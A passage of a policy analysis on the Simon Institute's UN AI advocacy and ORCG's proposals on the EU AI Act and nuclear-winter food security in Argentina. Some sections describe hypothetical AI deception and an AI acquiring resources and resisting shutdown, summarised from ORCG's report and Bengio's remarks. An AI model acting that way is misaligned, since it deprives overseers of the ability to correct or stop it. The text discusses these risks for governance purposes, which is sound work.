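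The submission also argued on technical grounds that developers "grow" these systems more than they design them. Adding computing power gives a model new capabilities, but nobody can predict which ones, and even the engineers don't know how the model reaches its conclusions. Nobody can reliably make such a system act on human values either, which researchers call the alignment problem. The institute argued that bias, misinformation, surveillance and a future loss of human control all stem from unaccountable developers and a lack of tools for seeing inside the models. People with very different worries could therefore support the same remedies.

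This argument was useful to an organization that had seen officials recoil from talk of existential risk, because it grouped loss of control with problems those officials already recognized. But it is only partly true, since a government that wants to spy on its citizens can do so with a model its engineers understand perfectly.

### Lessons for diplomats

Stauffer thinks the UN is badly prepared for AI. He told Xiao (2026), in *Interview with Maxime Stauffer*, that only about 2% of the UN system's publications concern science and technology, and that most member states have no tradition of governing advanced technology. (A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai posted the interview in March 2026, but Stauffer refers to the Compact's adoption as "last year", so he probably gave it in 2025.)

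The institute's training is meant to fill that gap. It has run a three-part briefing series for countries' permanent missions in Geneva and courses in English and French for missions in New York. Staff demonstrate AI systems live and hold sessions on narrower subjects, such as compute governance (controlling the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs). In 2025, the institute ran workshops to support the governments negotiating the UN's new AI bodies. It also advises individual officials privately.

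Outsiders can't easily evaluate this work, much of which "happens behind closed doors," according to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's *Communications Lead* job advertisement. Discretion makes sense because diplomats are more likely to ask basic questions when rivals can't hear them. Besides teaching diplomats, the institute recommends its own designs for the bodies they are negotiating.

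Diplomats can also learn about AI elsewhere. In February 2026 a charity that supports the UN held a morning meeting in New York for ambassadors, officials and experts, with opening remarks from the Kenyan, South Korean and British missions. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), participants discussed how a scientific panel can fail by claiming too little, which paralyses governments, or too much, which gives them false certainty.

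### What the institute recommended

The 2023 submission made four recommendations:

- a UN programme to build expertise, with scholarships for specialists from poorer countries and forecasters to study where AI is heading;
- international coordination of the firms that audit AI systems, modelled on a forum in which nuclear regulators share experience;
- common standards for reporting AI incidents, and protection for whistleblowers;
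- compatible safety standards that still leave room for national differences.

None of these is a scientific panel or a global dialogue, the two bodies that the UN eventually created. The institute was optimistic in calling audits a "win-win" because companies are eager to prove that they can be trusted. A company that expects to fail an audit has no such wish. The institute also wrongly described Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, as a set of hard-coded rules. The method trains a model to criticize and revise its own answers against written principles, but doesn't guarantee that the model will obey them. Such mistakes matter because the institute explains AI to people who can't check the explanation.

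When the first draft of the Compact appeared in 2024, the institute published a seven-page response. *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, a reader's summary, reports that the response praised the draft for proposing four new bodies or mechanisms instead of vague principles. The institute wanted governments to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI, so that they could restrict the most dangerous systems and still share the benefits of the rest. It asked for "red lines", thresholds of unacceptable risk that no developer should cross. It also wanted the draft to recognize what poorer countries contribute to the AI supply chain, and pointed out that the draft did not settle where or how countries would make decisions about AI.

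Four of the institute's staff, including both founders, co-wrote a more detailed proposal that August with 20 others. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single report could do everything governments wanted, because a report that involved every country would be slow, one that covered every subject would be shallow, and one that relied on peer-reviewed research would miss what companies knew about their newest models.

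They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, modeled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later, but the process takes five to seven years. Independent scientists outside the UN would write the other at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. It would continue the international report that the UK had commissioned in 2023 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the paper, not every author agreed with every point, so it is an imperfect guide to the institute's own view.

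By 2025 the institute was emphasizing speed. Its priority until September of that year was a UN panel that could "rapidly build consensus on emerging capabilities and risks" and that both the United States and China would support, according to *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, an invitation to an event in San Francisco.

### What governments adopted

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

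| Subject | Position of the institute or its staff | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting cycle | A UN report every few years and a separate annual one on advanced AI (Pouget and colleagues); by 2025, a panel that works rapidly | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs if the panel wants them |
| Role of governments | Help to write and approve the UN report (Pouget and colleagues) | Appoint the members and discuss progress with the co-chairs up to twice a year |
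| Scope | A wide range of risks and benefits for the UN report (Pouget and colleagues) | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Severe risks | Treat advanced AI separately and agree on red lines | No separate category and no red lines |
| Decisions | Settle where and how countries will decide | A yearly discussion of up to two days, with "common understandings" to follow in 2027 |

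The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose any conflicts of interest. They review existing research and may not prescribe policy.

The UN got an annual report that scientists write without government approval, which is close to the opposite of what the 2024 paper recommended. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a process could dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. On this question, the paper was closer to the developing countries than to the richer ones. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that his side wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel and more say in nominations. He says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the richer countries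 fervently opposed any channel for government influence, and that the two sides settled on a vague resolution. The panel had to invent its own rules of procedure.

The institute came somewhat closer to getting the speed it wanted, since an annual report is quick by UN standards. An earlier draft, reproduced in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), would have suited it better still. That draft asked the panel to assess the "capabilities" of AI as well as its risks, through "timely and adaptive outputs". The final mandate omits both phrases. The panel can still write about capabilities, because it can hardly assess risks without considering them, but a government that dislikes the subject can now cite the mandate's wording to object.

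For a longtermist, the resolution's biggest disappointment is its treatment of severe risks. It refers to risks in general and to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which is one of seven topics for the Dialogue. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help achieve the UN's development goals and close digital divides. Both bodies must keep to civilian uses, so neither can examine AI in nuclear command or in weapons, where a mistake could kill the most people soonest.

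### Who proposed the panel and the Dialogue?

Both ideas came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led its research, recounts in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) that the advisory body recommended the panel and the Dialogue, governments wrote them into the Compact in 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain then led what she calls an arduous negotiation over the details. She has an interest in the advisory body's reputation, but Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, also calls the panel the direct product of the advisory body's recommendation. Pouget and colleagues noted in August 2024 that drafts of the Compact already included the panel.

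Many organizations also tried to influence the details. The Future of Life Institute had gathered 41 people from 25 organizations to advise on AI in the Compact. ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) was a joint letter to the negotiators from groups and individuals who had followed the Compact. In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, Nabil (2025) addressed the negotiators from Washington on behalf of a taxpayers' foundation.

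Some requests match the final text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended publishing the annual report in time for the Dialogue, and under the resolution the panel presents it there. Governments did not adopt the proposal's provision letting an advisory council amend the report by a two-thirds vote. A coalition of campaign groups wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules and a ban on members with industry backing, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The coalition got a duty to disclose but no ban, and Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

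The Simon Institute was one of many participants. Its first submission did not ask for the panel, and the resolution does not include its distinctive requests, for red lines and a separate approach to advanced AI. Its workshops may have helped delegates reach agreement, or reach it sooner, which would be a contribution to a negotiation that could easily have collapsed. On the five-step scale, governments adopted and implemented the panel, but the institute probably contributed at the second step, understanding.

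### The panel's first report

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and on 3 March they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio had also led the UK-commissioned report, and Pouget and colleagues had suggested that scientists who worked on both reports could help connect them.

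In its *FAQ* on the panel, the United Nations had promised the first annual report for July 2026. The panel's forty members, who mostly met online, could not write it in four months. On 1 July they published a shorter document, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The full report should be ready for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

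The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, democracy and children. The panel found that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do, and that the benefits will go mainly to places that already have strong institutions, skills and infrastructure. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems. The panel said governments need good evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late if they wait for it.

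The panel's report did cover severe risks, although its mandate didn't mention them. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the panel saw no guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and quoted Bengio on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". This partly answers the fear that a UN report would leave such risks out. But the lack of a guarantee is a weak finding, since it also applies to many older technologies, and a minister can't learn from it how likely a catastrophe is or what to do first.

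The panel's funding has also led to attacks on its independence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* reports that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for the panel's work, and finds this awkward for a body that warns about concentrated power. The arrangement follows from the resolution, in which governments told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invited donors to supply the rest. Donors don't necessarily control what the scientists write, and the UN has no right to review or approve the findings, but a government that dislikes the panel's conclusions can still use the list of donors to cast doubt on them.

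### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people took part, including representatives of over 170 countries, according to the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a meeting about the risks of the United States and China pulling further ahead of everyone else in AI. Most governments wanted to discuss this, and they had asked for a strong focus on development in the earlier consultations, which more than 40 countries joined.

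The Dialogue can't regulate anything. Its co-chairs write a summary, and the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will try to negotiate common understandings on priorities for governing AI. Governments will then review the Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nevertheless call the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other places for countries to cooperate are disappearing. Fournier-Tombs goes further and regards global technical consensus as a prerequisite for any worldwide commitment on AI. That is too strong, since states have signed arms control treaties without a standing panel of scientists, but an agreed set of facts would make it harder for a government to present a political objection as a scientific one.

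It is unclear what the Simon Institute did at the Dialogue. The meeting was open to all relevant stakeholders, and the institute is based in the host city, but the resolution gives the formal tasks to the co-chairs, the panel and governments. The institute's known contributions, its recommendations and the workshops for negotiators, came before the meeting.

### The United States says no

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, so neither the United States nor any other government forced a vote. Six months later, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the United States objected. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," its representative, Lovelace, said, adding that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, Lovelace also complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had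 chosen the panel.

The first complaint is weak because the panel can't make rules or even recommend them, so no one is ceding authority to it. The complaint makes more sense as a warning about what might come next, since people who want binding rules on AI hope that shared science will lead to them. Stauffer wants such rules, and told Xiao that the world needs a "global safety and verification regime" to check whether developers follow safety rules.

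The complaint about selection has more substance. Guterres said the 40 names followed an independent review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three belong to the UN system and now supply the panel's secretariat, which the third coordinates. Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to that office and wanted to draw on a wider range of UN bodies.

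The American position is a serious setback for the institute, which had wanted a panel supported by both AI powers. The panel was set up on time, but without American support. China is not fully committed to the UN route either. Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reports that the UN's forum is advancing, while China hopes to build alternative institutions for governing AI. The panel can study published research without either government's help, but an agreement to limit frontier AI would achieve little unless both took part.

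### The institute in 2026

The institute had already begun to look beyond the UN. In 2025 it was exploring projects to improve relations between the United States and China on AI, on the theory that each side may act on false assumptions about the other. It presents itself as a neutral facilitator.

The institute's language is less neutral than that, and it varies with the audience. In the San Francisco invitation, it argued that "the West" needs both export controls and better diplomacy "to keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check". In the interview for the Shanghai centre, Stauffer criticized Western-led efforts such as the UK's AI summits as too dominated by rich countries, praised the UN's as more legitimate, and listed trade wars and sanctions among the dangers of misunderstanding. These views are compatible, but a mediator needs the trust of both sides, and each could easily read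 what the other was told.

By July 2026, *Exciting opportunities at Principles of Intelligence, the Simon Institute, and LEEP*, a recruitment notice for the effective altruism community, described the Simon Institute as a think tank at the intersection of "frontier AI governance and international diplomacy". The institute was hiring for four specialist posts, so it still had enough work after turning to AI and, apparently, enough money.

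The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance has changed its vocabulary gradually. An older job advertisement said it supported the governance of "emerging technologies and existential risks". Giving What We Can's *Simon Institute*, a page for donors, mentions global catastrophic risks and a "flourishing future" before it comes to AI. Digital Watch's profile still says that governing new technology requires long-term thinking, a view almost any policy institute would accept. The more distinctive idea, that people not yet born have a strong moral claim on governments today, now remains mainly in the institute's name. The fear of catastrophe is still more visible, in Stauffer's warnings about loss of control, and diplomats can share it without holding any view about the distant future.

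## What did the Spanish observatory ask of Spain and the European Union?

The volunteer project that became ORCG began by studying planning for fires, floods and tsunamis. In 2021, Sevilla, García and Aristizábal held interviews at two national, two regional and two municipal civil-protection bodies to find out how Spain chooses which disasters to prepare for. Two years later, a paid team was sending proposals on AI to the Spanish government and the European Union.

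### How Spain chooses its disasters

The law largely determines which disasters Spain prepares for, including rare ones. *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España* (Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal, 2021), the report on the interviews, lists ten kinds of hazard named in a 2015 law, from forest fires to nuclear accidents and war. Leonardo Marcos González, the national director of civil protection, said the law covers the most important hazards by frequency. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the state also has a tsunami plan, for which the precedent is the eighteenth-century Lisbon earthquake. Andalusia's director, Agustín Muñoz Martín, was preparing for a tsunami partly because of Lisbon but mainly because the rules required it.

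Hazards not on the list fall under a general emergency plan. Marcos gave the example of a solar storm that disables the electricity grid, and said such hazards showed the need for a flexible response. Juan Esteban Rodas, a lieutenant colonel in the army's emergency unit, said that without more resources, taking on new priorities would mean dropping others. Francisco Manuel Pérez Costa, who runs civil protection in Seville, admitted that administrations mostly react to disasters and that new plans have usually followed a catastrophe.

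In *Takeaways from our interviews of Spanish Civil Protection servants*, Sevilla, García and Aristizábal (2021) reported that the officials they interviewed were very open to collaboration. But in a comment under the article, Sevilla said he thought Spanish civil protection would not consider planning for specific global catastrophic risks. Officials believed in resilience, he wrote, but thought advance planning was nearly useless for events that don't recur. They were also constrained by law, since adding a hazard to the national list would require new legislation.

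The officials' case was reasonable, since no agency can write a plan for every conceivable disaster and a general plan also covers the ones nobody has thought of. COVID-19 tested this approach, with mixed results. Sevilla judged the civil-protection response prompt and good once the government had declared a state of alarm, because committees at every level brought in doctors and other specialists. Before the declaration, civil protection had done almost nothing. The army unit kept disinfecting public places even after it was obvious that the virus spread through the air. Enrique López Ventura, the emergencies director at Madrid's city hall, said the pandemic had taught him the value of planning ahead. One difficulty was knowing whom to call in a new kind of emergency, and he gave undertakers as an example.

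The three volunteers, García, Sevilla and Aristizábal, wanted Spain to look further ahead and to write plans for food-chain disruption, nuclear war, extreme climate change, AI and pandemics. In December 2021 they announced that they would sign an agreement to help Madrid's city hall improve its risk plans, and that they were organizing a workshop for civil servants. The city had already hired Atos, a large consultancy, to update its emergency plan. The volunteers' interviews suggested that changing the legal list of hazards would be most useful, but they did not include this among their next steps.

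### From volunteers to "scientific diplomacy"

ORCG started in February 2023, originally under the name Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Torres and colleagues call it a "scientific diplomacy organization" that connects decision-makers with experts and publishes evidence-based proposals. Scientific diplomacy usually refers to scientific cooperation between countries, but ORCG used the term for something closer to ordinary policy advice. In a paper for EU negotiators, it called itself a "science-policy organisation" instead. Both labels present the group as a source of expertise, and an official can accept either one without having an opinion about longtermism.

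In its first nine months the team produced four reports and four academic articles. Three of the reports dealt wholly or mainly with Latin America, including its food supply and infectious diseases. The fourth was about AI in Spain.

### The report on AI risk

*Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), by Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, divides the dangers of AI into two classes, without ranking them. Adversarial risks have an identifiable culprit, which may be a government, a criminal, a terrorist or the AI system itself. Examples are cyberattacks, the manipulation of users, and strategic technologies such as autonomous weapons. Structural risks come from using AI on a very large scale, even if nobody intends any harm. They include mass unemployment, inequality, amplified bias, unreliable information and the automation of critical decisions, with nuclear command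 as the extreme case.

Longtermists worry most about harm caused by the AI system itself, which the paper singled out as a new kind of risk that would need new solutions. It argued that developers may fail to specify what they want, and that a system that behaves well in training may turn out to have learned a different goal once conditions change. Such a system could also be hard to stop. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. As evidence, the paper cited an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps without being rewarded for touching them. The paper acknowledged that this case was harmless. The experiment shows that useful intermediate goals can emerge without anyone teaching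 them, but it provides little evidence about how likely a dangerous version is.

Most of the recommendations concerned Spain's AI "sandbox", a test environment where companies practice complying with the coming EU law under official supervision. Preparations had begun in the second half of 2022, and the government expected the trial to last about three years. The observatory made nine proposals.

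| Subject | What the authors wanted |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Officials look for models trained with more than 10^25 operations; developers register them at least three months before sale |
| Audits | Outside auditors check those models; other developers check their own |
| Red teaming (simulated attacks) | A paid network of independent specialists looks for dangerous uses |
| Risk management | Clearer rules on how hard developers must look for risks, and how much risk may remain |
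| Incidents | An anonymous database of accidents and foreseeable risks, with a public report every year |
| Liability | The original developer stays responsible when others change the system's purpose |
| Withdrawal | A plan for inspecting harmful products and taking them off the market |
| Foundation models | The EU law covers these general-purpose models explicitly |
| Military AI | Guidelines based on humanitarian law, because the EU law exempts military systems |

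The first two proposals suited Spain poorly. The observatory estimated that only OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed the 10^25 mark, and conceded that neither Spain nor Europe was training models on the American or Chinese scale. Unless a foreign laboratory joined, the sandbox would have had nobody to apply the strictest rules to. The observatory argued that Spain could develop the practice on smaller systems, other EU countries would copy it, and the pull of the EU market, known as the Brussels effect, would then spread it further. But Toni Lorente of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned in an interview with the observatory that if the sandbox left out general-purpose systems, its lessons might not apply to them.

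The proposals on risk management and incidents were more practical because any company in the sandbox could have tried them. Spain's cybersecurity institute already kept a public list of more than 75,000 software vulnerabilities, which gave officials a model for the database.

Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist in the European Parliament, wrote the report's foreword. He called the report an excellent step towards public awareness of AI's risks, and spent most of the foreword on the Parliament's position on the AI Act. He considered equal access to education about AI the most important point. He did not mention training compute, the sandbox or AI systems escaping human control. The small new organization had got a lawmaker's attention within months, but he did not endorse any of its nine proposals.

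### Why the Council presidency mattered

The presidency of the Council of the EU rotates among member states every six months. The country that holds it drafts compromises between the governments, then negotiates on their behalf with the European Parliament in meetings called trilogues. Spain held the presidency during the last trilogues on the AI Act, so Spanish officials drafted the governments' position. ORCG had already published a report and made contacts in Spain.

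The negotiators also had a problem that matched ORCG's expertise. Earlier that year the Parliament had voted to impose obligations on all foundation models. Smaller developers found some of them too burdensome, while ORCG thought them too vague to control the most capable models. In October the Spanish presidency proposed a separate category for "very capable foundation models", which won broad support at a trilogue that month, but the negotiators still had to define it. One possible definition was based on the computing power used to train a model. Sevilla knew a great deal about this because he also worked at Epoch, a research group that estimates how much computing power developers use for training.

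The politics were less favourable. Google (2023) had told policymakers in October that thresholds based on computing power, data or user numbers were unsuitable. France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish compromise at the end of November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) listed foundation models among twelve topics still to be settled at the fifth trilogue. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes as some of the heaviest lobbying of the talks.

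### What ORCG asked for, and what the EU adopted

ORCG's main contribution to the trilogues was *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), a short paper in English that made six recommendations and put draft legal clauses on the first page for negotiators to copy. A second paper by Bas, *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, explained how officials could decide which models belonged in the strictest category.

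The method relies on the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and an outsider can check the figure. An auditor multiplies the speed of the chips by the share of that speed used, usually 30 to 40%, and by the training time. For example, a cluster capable of 10^19 operations per second, running at 35% of that speed for 33 days, performs about 10^25 operations. The auditor can compare the result with the developer's budget and the size of the model.

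Bas suggested a starting threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the Spanish report. The second paper lists nine models above that threshold, from developers including Google, Anthropic and Baidu, but only GPT-4 was above 10^25. Bas argued that the law should not contain any fixed number, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing a model needs. He cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance halves every 5 to 13 months. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in roughly one and a half to three and a half years, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models.

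| Subject | ORCG's request in autumn 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest category | "Frontier models", initially above 10^24 FLOP | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Place of the threshold | Outside the law, with regular updates | In the law, but the European Commission can change it |
| Testing | Independent experts lead evaluations and red teaming | Developers must evaluate and attack their models, but may use their own staff |
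| Risk management | Throughout the model's life, with outside experts | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| After release | Control over access, usage logs and emergency plans | Developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and protect the model against theft and attack |
| Supervisor | An AI Office independent of the Commission | An AI Office within the Commission |
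| Open-source models | No exemption for frontier models | No exemption from the systemic-risk duties |

The EU adopted the general approach that ORCG wanted but rejected or weakened several of its specific requests. The most important loss was independent testing. ORCG had asked for outside auditors because a developer that checks its own model has an interest in the result. The higher threshold also left out eight of the nine models on ORCG's list.

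### Did lawmakers adopt ORCG's proposals?

ORCG's *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, published in early 2024, welcomes the final text's rules on evaluation, risk management and incidents. It says the group was pleased to have "contributed with information" to the formula that ties obligations to criteria such as training compute. This is a modest claim, and ORCG gave the Spanish presidency most of the praise for the deal. The retrospective's evidence is a timeline and a selection of ORCG's own papers, which show what the group published and when, but not whether anybody used it.

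Others had already proposed the main ideas. The second paper credits the idea of a separate tier to other researchers and then to the presidency. ORCG's journal article on the Parliament's draft (Bas, Salinas and colleagues, 2024, in *The EU AI Act*) describes two similar schemes. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, had proposed a category of "systemic foundation models" that officials would identify partly by their computing power. The Spanish presidency had proposed "high-impact foundation models", with thresholds for the Commission to set. Outside Europe, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

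ORCG's proposals partly repeated what the wider field already recommended. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, listed three much larger organizations, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute, among those that wanted obligations on foundation models, and noted that several groups favoured tiers. ORCG was not fully independent of this field. For its Spanish report, it interviewed Risto Uuk, who worked on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, and it took the three-month registration period from an interview with the AI governance researcher Markus Anderljung.

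Similar wording isn't evidence of ORCG's influence either, because ORCG sometimes reused the Parliament's own phrases. In its draft clause on testing, ORCG asked for appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity", a list it copied from the Parliament's earlier text. Copying was sensible, because negotiators accept familiar language more easily.

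The 10^25 threshold is weaker evidence of ORCG's influence than it first appears. ORCG had published that number in its Spanish report months before the deal, and it ended up in the law. But by the autumn ORCG was telling negotiators to start at 10^24, so those who chose the higher figure were not following its latest advice. They may have chosen it because it covered GPT-4 and almost no other models, which suited governments that feared overregulation.

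One piece of outside evidence supports ORCG's reputation on this subject. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of the law's compute threshold meant to help European policymakers apply the rules. Sevilla was one of the four outside researchers who wrote it. But the study was commissioned more than a year after the deal, and Sevilla's work at Epoch would have qualified him for it without ORCG.

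ORCG may well have helped some negotiators understand how to measure training compute, which is the second of its own five steps of policy change. The separate tier would almost certainly have entered the law without ORCG, because the presidency, parliamentary advisers and far bigger organizations were already working on it. Any difference ORCG made to the law was probably in technical details. An email from a negotiator or a draft with ORCG's comments could show otherwise, but ORCG's public account includes neither.

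How well the formula works is also uncertain. ORCG praised it for making regulation more precise, but *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that "systemic risk" is a flexible and uncertain legal category that stands in for knowledge regulators lack about these models. The compute threshold is precise, but it is based on the size of a training run, and regulators still have to judge what danger follows from that size. Bas made a related point in 2023, warning that smaller, specialized models for drug discovery or hacking could be dangerous too.

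Developers have had to meet the obligations on general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines and recalls, would begin in August 2026. ORCG meanwhile kept working on European AI policy. Its Spanish report had proposed stricter conditions for developers who use Europe's public supercomputers, and *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) later examined what those machines could do for AI research.

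### Spain's AI bill

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each government must still name its supervisors and set up a system of fines. Spain's cabinet approved a bill for this on 26 May 2026. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, will oversee most systems that other product laws don't cover, alongside the data protection agency and the judges' governing council. The worst offences carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. AESIA will also run a permanent national sandbox. The ministry called the first sandbox satisfactory and said it put Spain ahead of its EU obligations.

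On 8 June the lower house sent the bill to its economic committee, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a parliamentary dossier from August. Spain had been early with its sandbox but was slower to legislate than Italy, which passed an AI law in September 2025, and Germany, which adopted its implementing law in July 2026.

There is no sign that ORCG contributed to the bill. The ministry's announcement does not mention the group, and the bill overlaps only slightly with its 2023 report. The bill and the report both give AESIA a central role and value the sandbox, but the government had plans for these before ORCG published anything. The bill's main addition to the EU rules is an inventory of the AI systems that national public bodies use in administrative procedures. The ministry says many participants in a public consultation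 asked for this, but does not name them. ORCG could have been one of them, but the inventory is about transparency in public offices and was not among ORCG's nine proposals.

The division of responsibilities within the EU also gave Spain little say over ORCG's main concerns. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a Spanish law can't decide who tests the most capable ones or how much training compute subjects them to stricter rules. After 2023, a group that wanted to change those rules had to persuade officials in Brussels, where being Spanish helped much less.

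The Spanish government has since shown it can still change EU law on AI when it cares about a subject. Spain proposed, with French support, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, and the EU agreed to it in May 2026. The ministry linked the proposal to the outcry over nude images of women and children created by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Like Spain's older emergency plans, the ban followed a harm people had already seen.

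## What did the observatory propose in Latin America?

In Latin America, ORCG worked mainly on food and disease. Its most detailed proposal was a plan to feed Argentina, and perhaps its neighbours, if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption reduced sunlight for years. It also proposed ways to detect new diseases in Guatemala, counted the region's high-containment laboratories, and asked governments across the region to plan for global catastrophes.

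### Choosing countries by strength and weakness

ORCG looks for countries that could help others through a catastrophe, or that are especially vulnerable to one. According to ORCG's *Teoría de Cambio*, staff use scoring tables, consult experts, and meet officials to gauge their interest. Argentina is its main example of a country that could help others. Guatemala is closer to the vulnerable kind because, in ORCG's experience, detecting new diseases gets little attention or money there.

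ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* reproduces the 2023 scores from INFORM, a general risk index that rates countries' exposure to disasters and their ability to cope. The scores show the same contrast, with Argentina at 2.9 out of 10, a low risk, and Guatemala at 5.1, a high one.

In an early recruitment notice, ORCG, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, listed Mexico, Colombia and Chile as its next priorities and suggested studying food supplies in tropical countries. In March 2023 Sevilla and colleagues announced that the new team would spend its limited money on food security in a nuclear winter. Staff then scored the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America on their supply chains, political stability, government effectiveness and ability to grow enough food in such a winter. Argentina, Uruguay and Chile came out as priorities. ORCG chose Argentina, which was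 not in its original plan, because it could produce the most food.

Limiting the comparison to Spanish-speaking countries made sense for a small Spanish-speaking team. But it left out Brazil, the region's largest country, whose food and fuel exports Argentina would need in a crisis.

### What a nuclear winter does to harvests

The worst case in Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (2023) is a nuclear war whose fires send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Temperatures would fall by 7 to 15°C, sunlight by 15 to 80% and rainfall by 20 to 70%. World calorie production would drop by 80 to 90%, and about three-quarters of humanity could starve within two years. Food stocks would run out months into a cold period lasting years.

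A smaller war might produce 5 million tonnes of soot and cut world production by 7%. Even that would be the largest fall since the UN's food agency began keeping records.

ORCG roughly estimates the yearly chance of a nuclear war at about 1%, a supervolcanic eruption at 0.01%, and a giant asteroid impact at 0.0001%. The worst case for a nuclear war is less likely than 1%, because the amount of soot would depend on the weapons and their targets.

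Argentina would suffer less from a nuclear winter than most countries because, like New Zealand, it lies in the temperate part of the southern hemisphere. *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis et al., 2024) reproduces estimates of how Argentina's food output would change in the second year after a nuclear war. Output would rise by 7% with 16 million tonnes of soot, but fall by 33% with 47 million tonnes and by 74% with 150 million tonnes.

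A 74% loss would still leave a lot of food, because Argentina's farms produce about 28,000 kilocalories a day per inhabitant, more than 13 times what a person needs. Much of this now feeds animals or becomes biofuel. ORCG and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that studies how to feed people after such a catastrophe, modelled what would happen if that changed.

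| Situation | Kilocalories per person per day | Compared with a need of 2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Today, all food produced | 28,000 | 13 times |
| Today, after animal feed and biofuel | About 4,800 | 2.3 times |
| 150 million tonnes of soot, no adaptation | 1,500 | 71% |
| The same, with feed and biofuel crops redirected to people | About 7,800 | 3.7 times |
| The same, with new food sources, greenhouses and nearly twice the cropland | 14,000 | 6.7 times |

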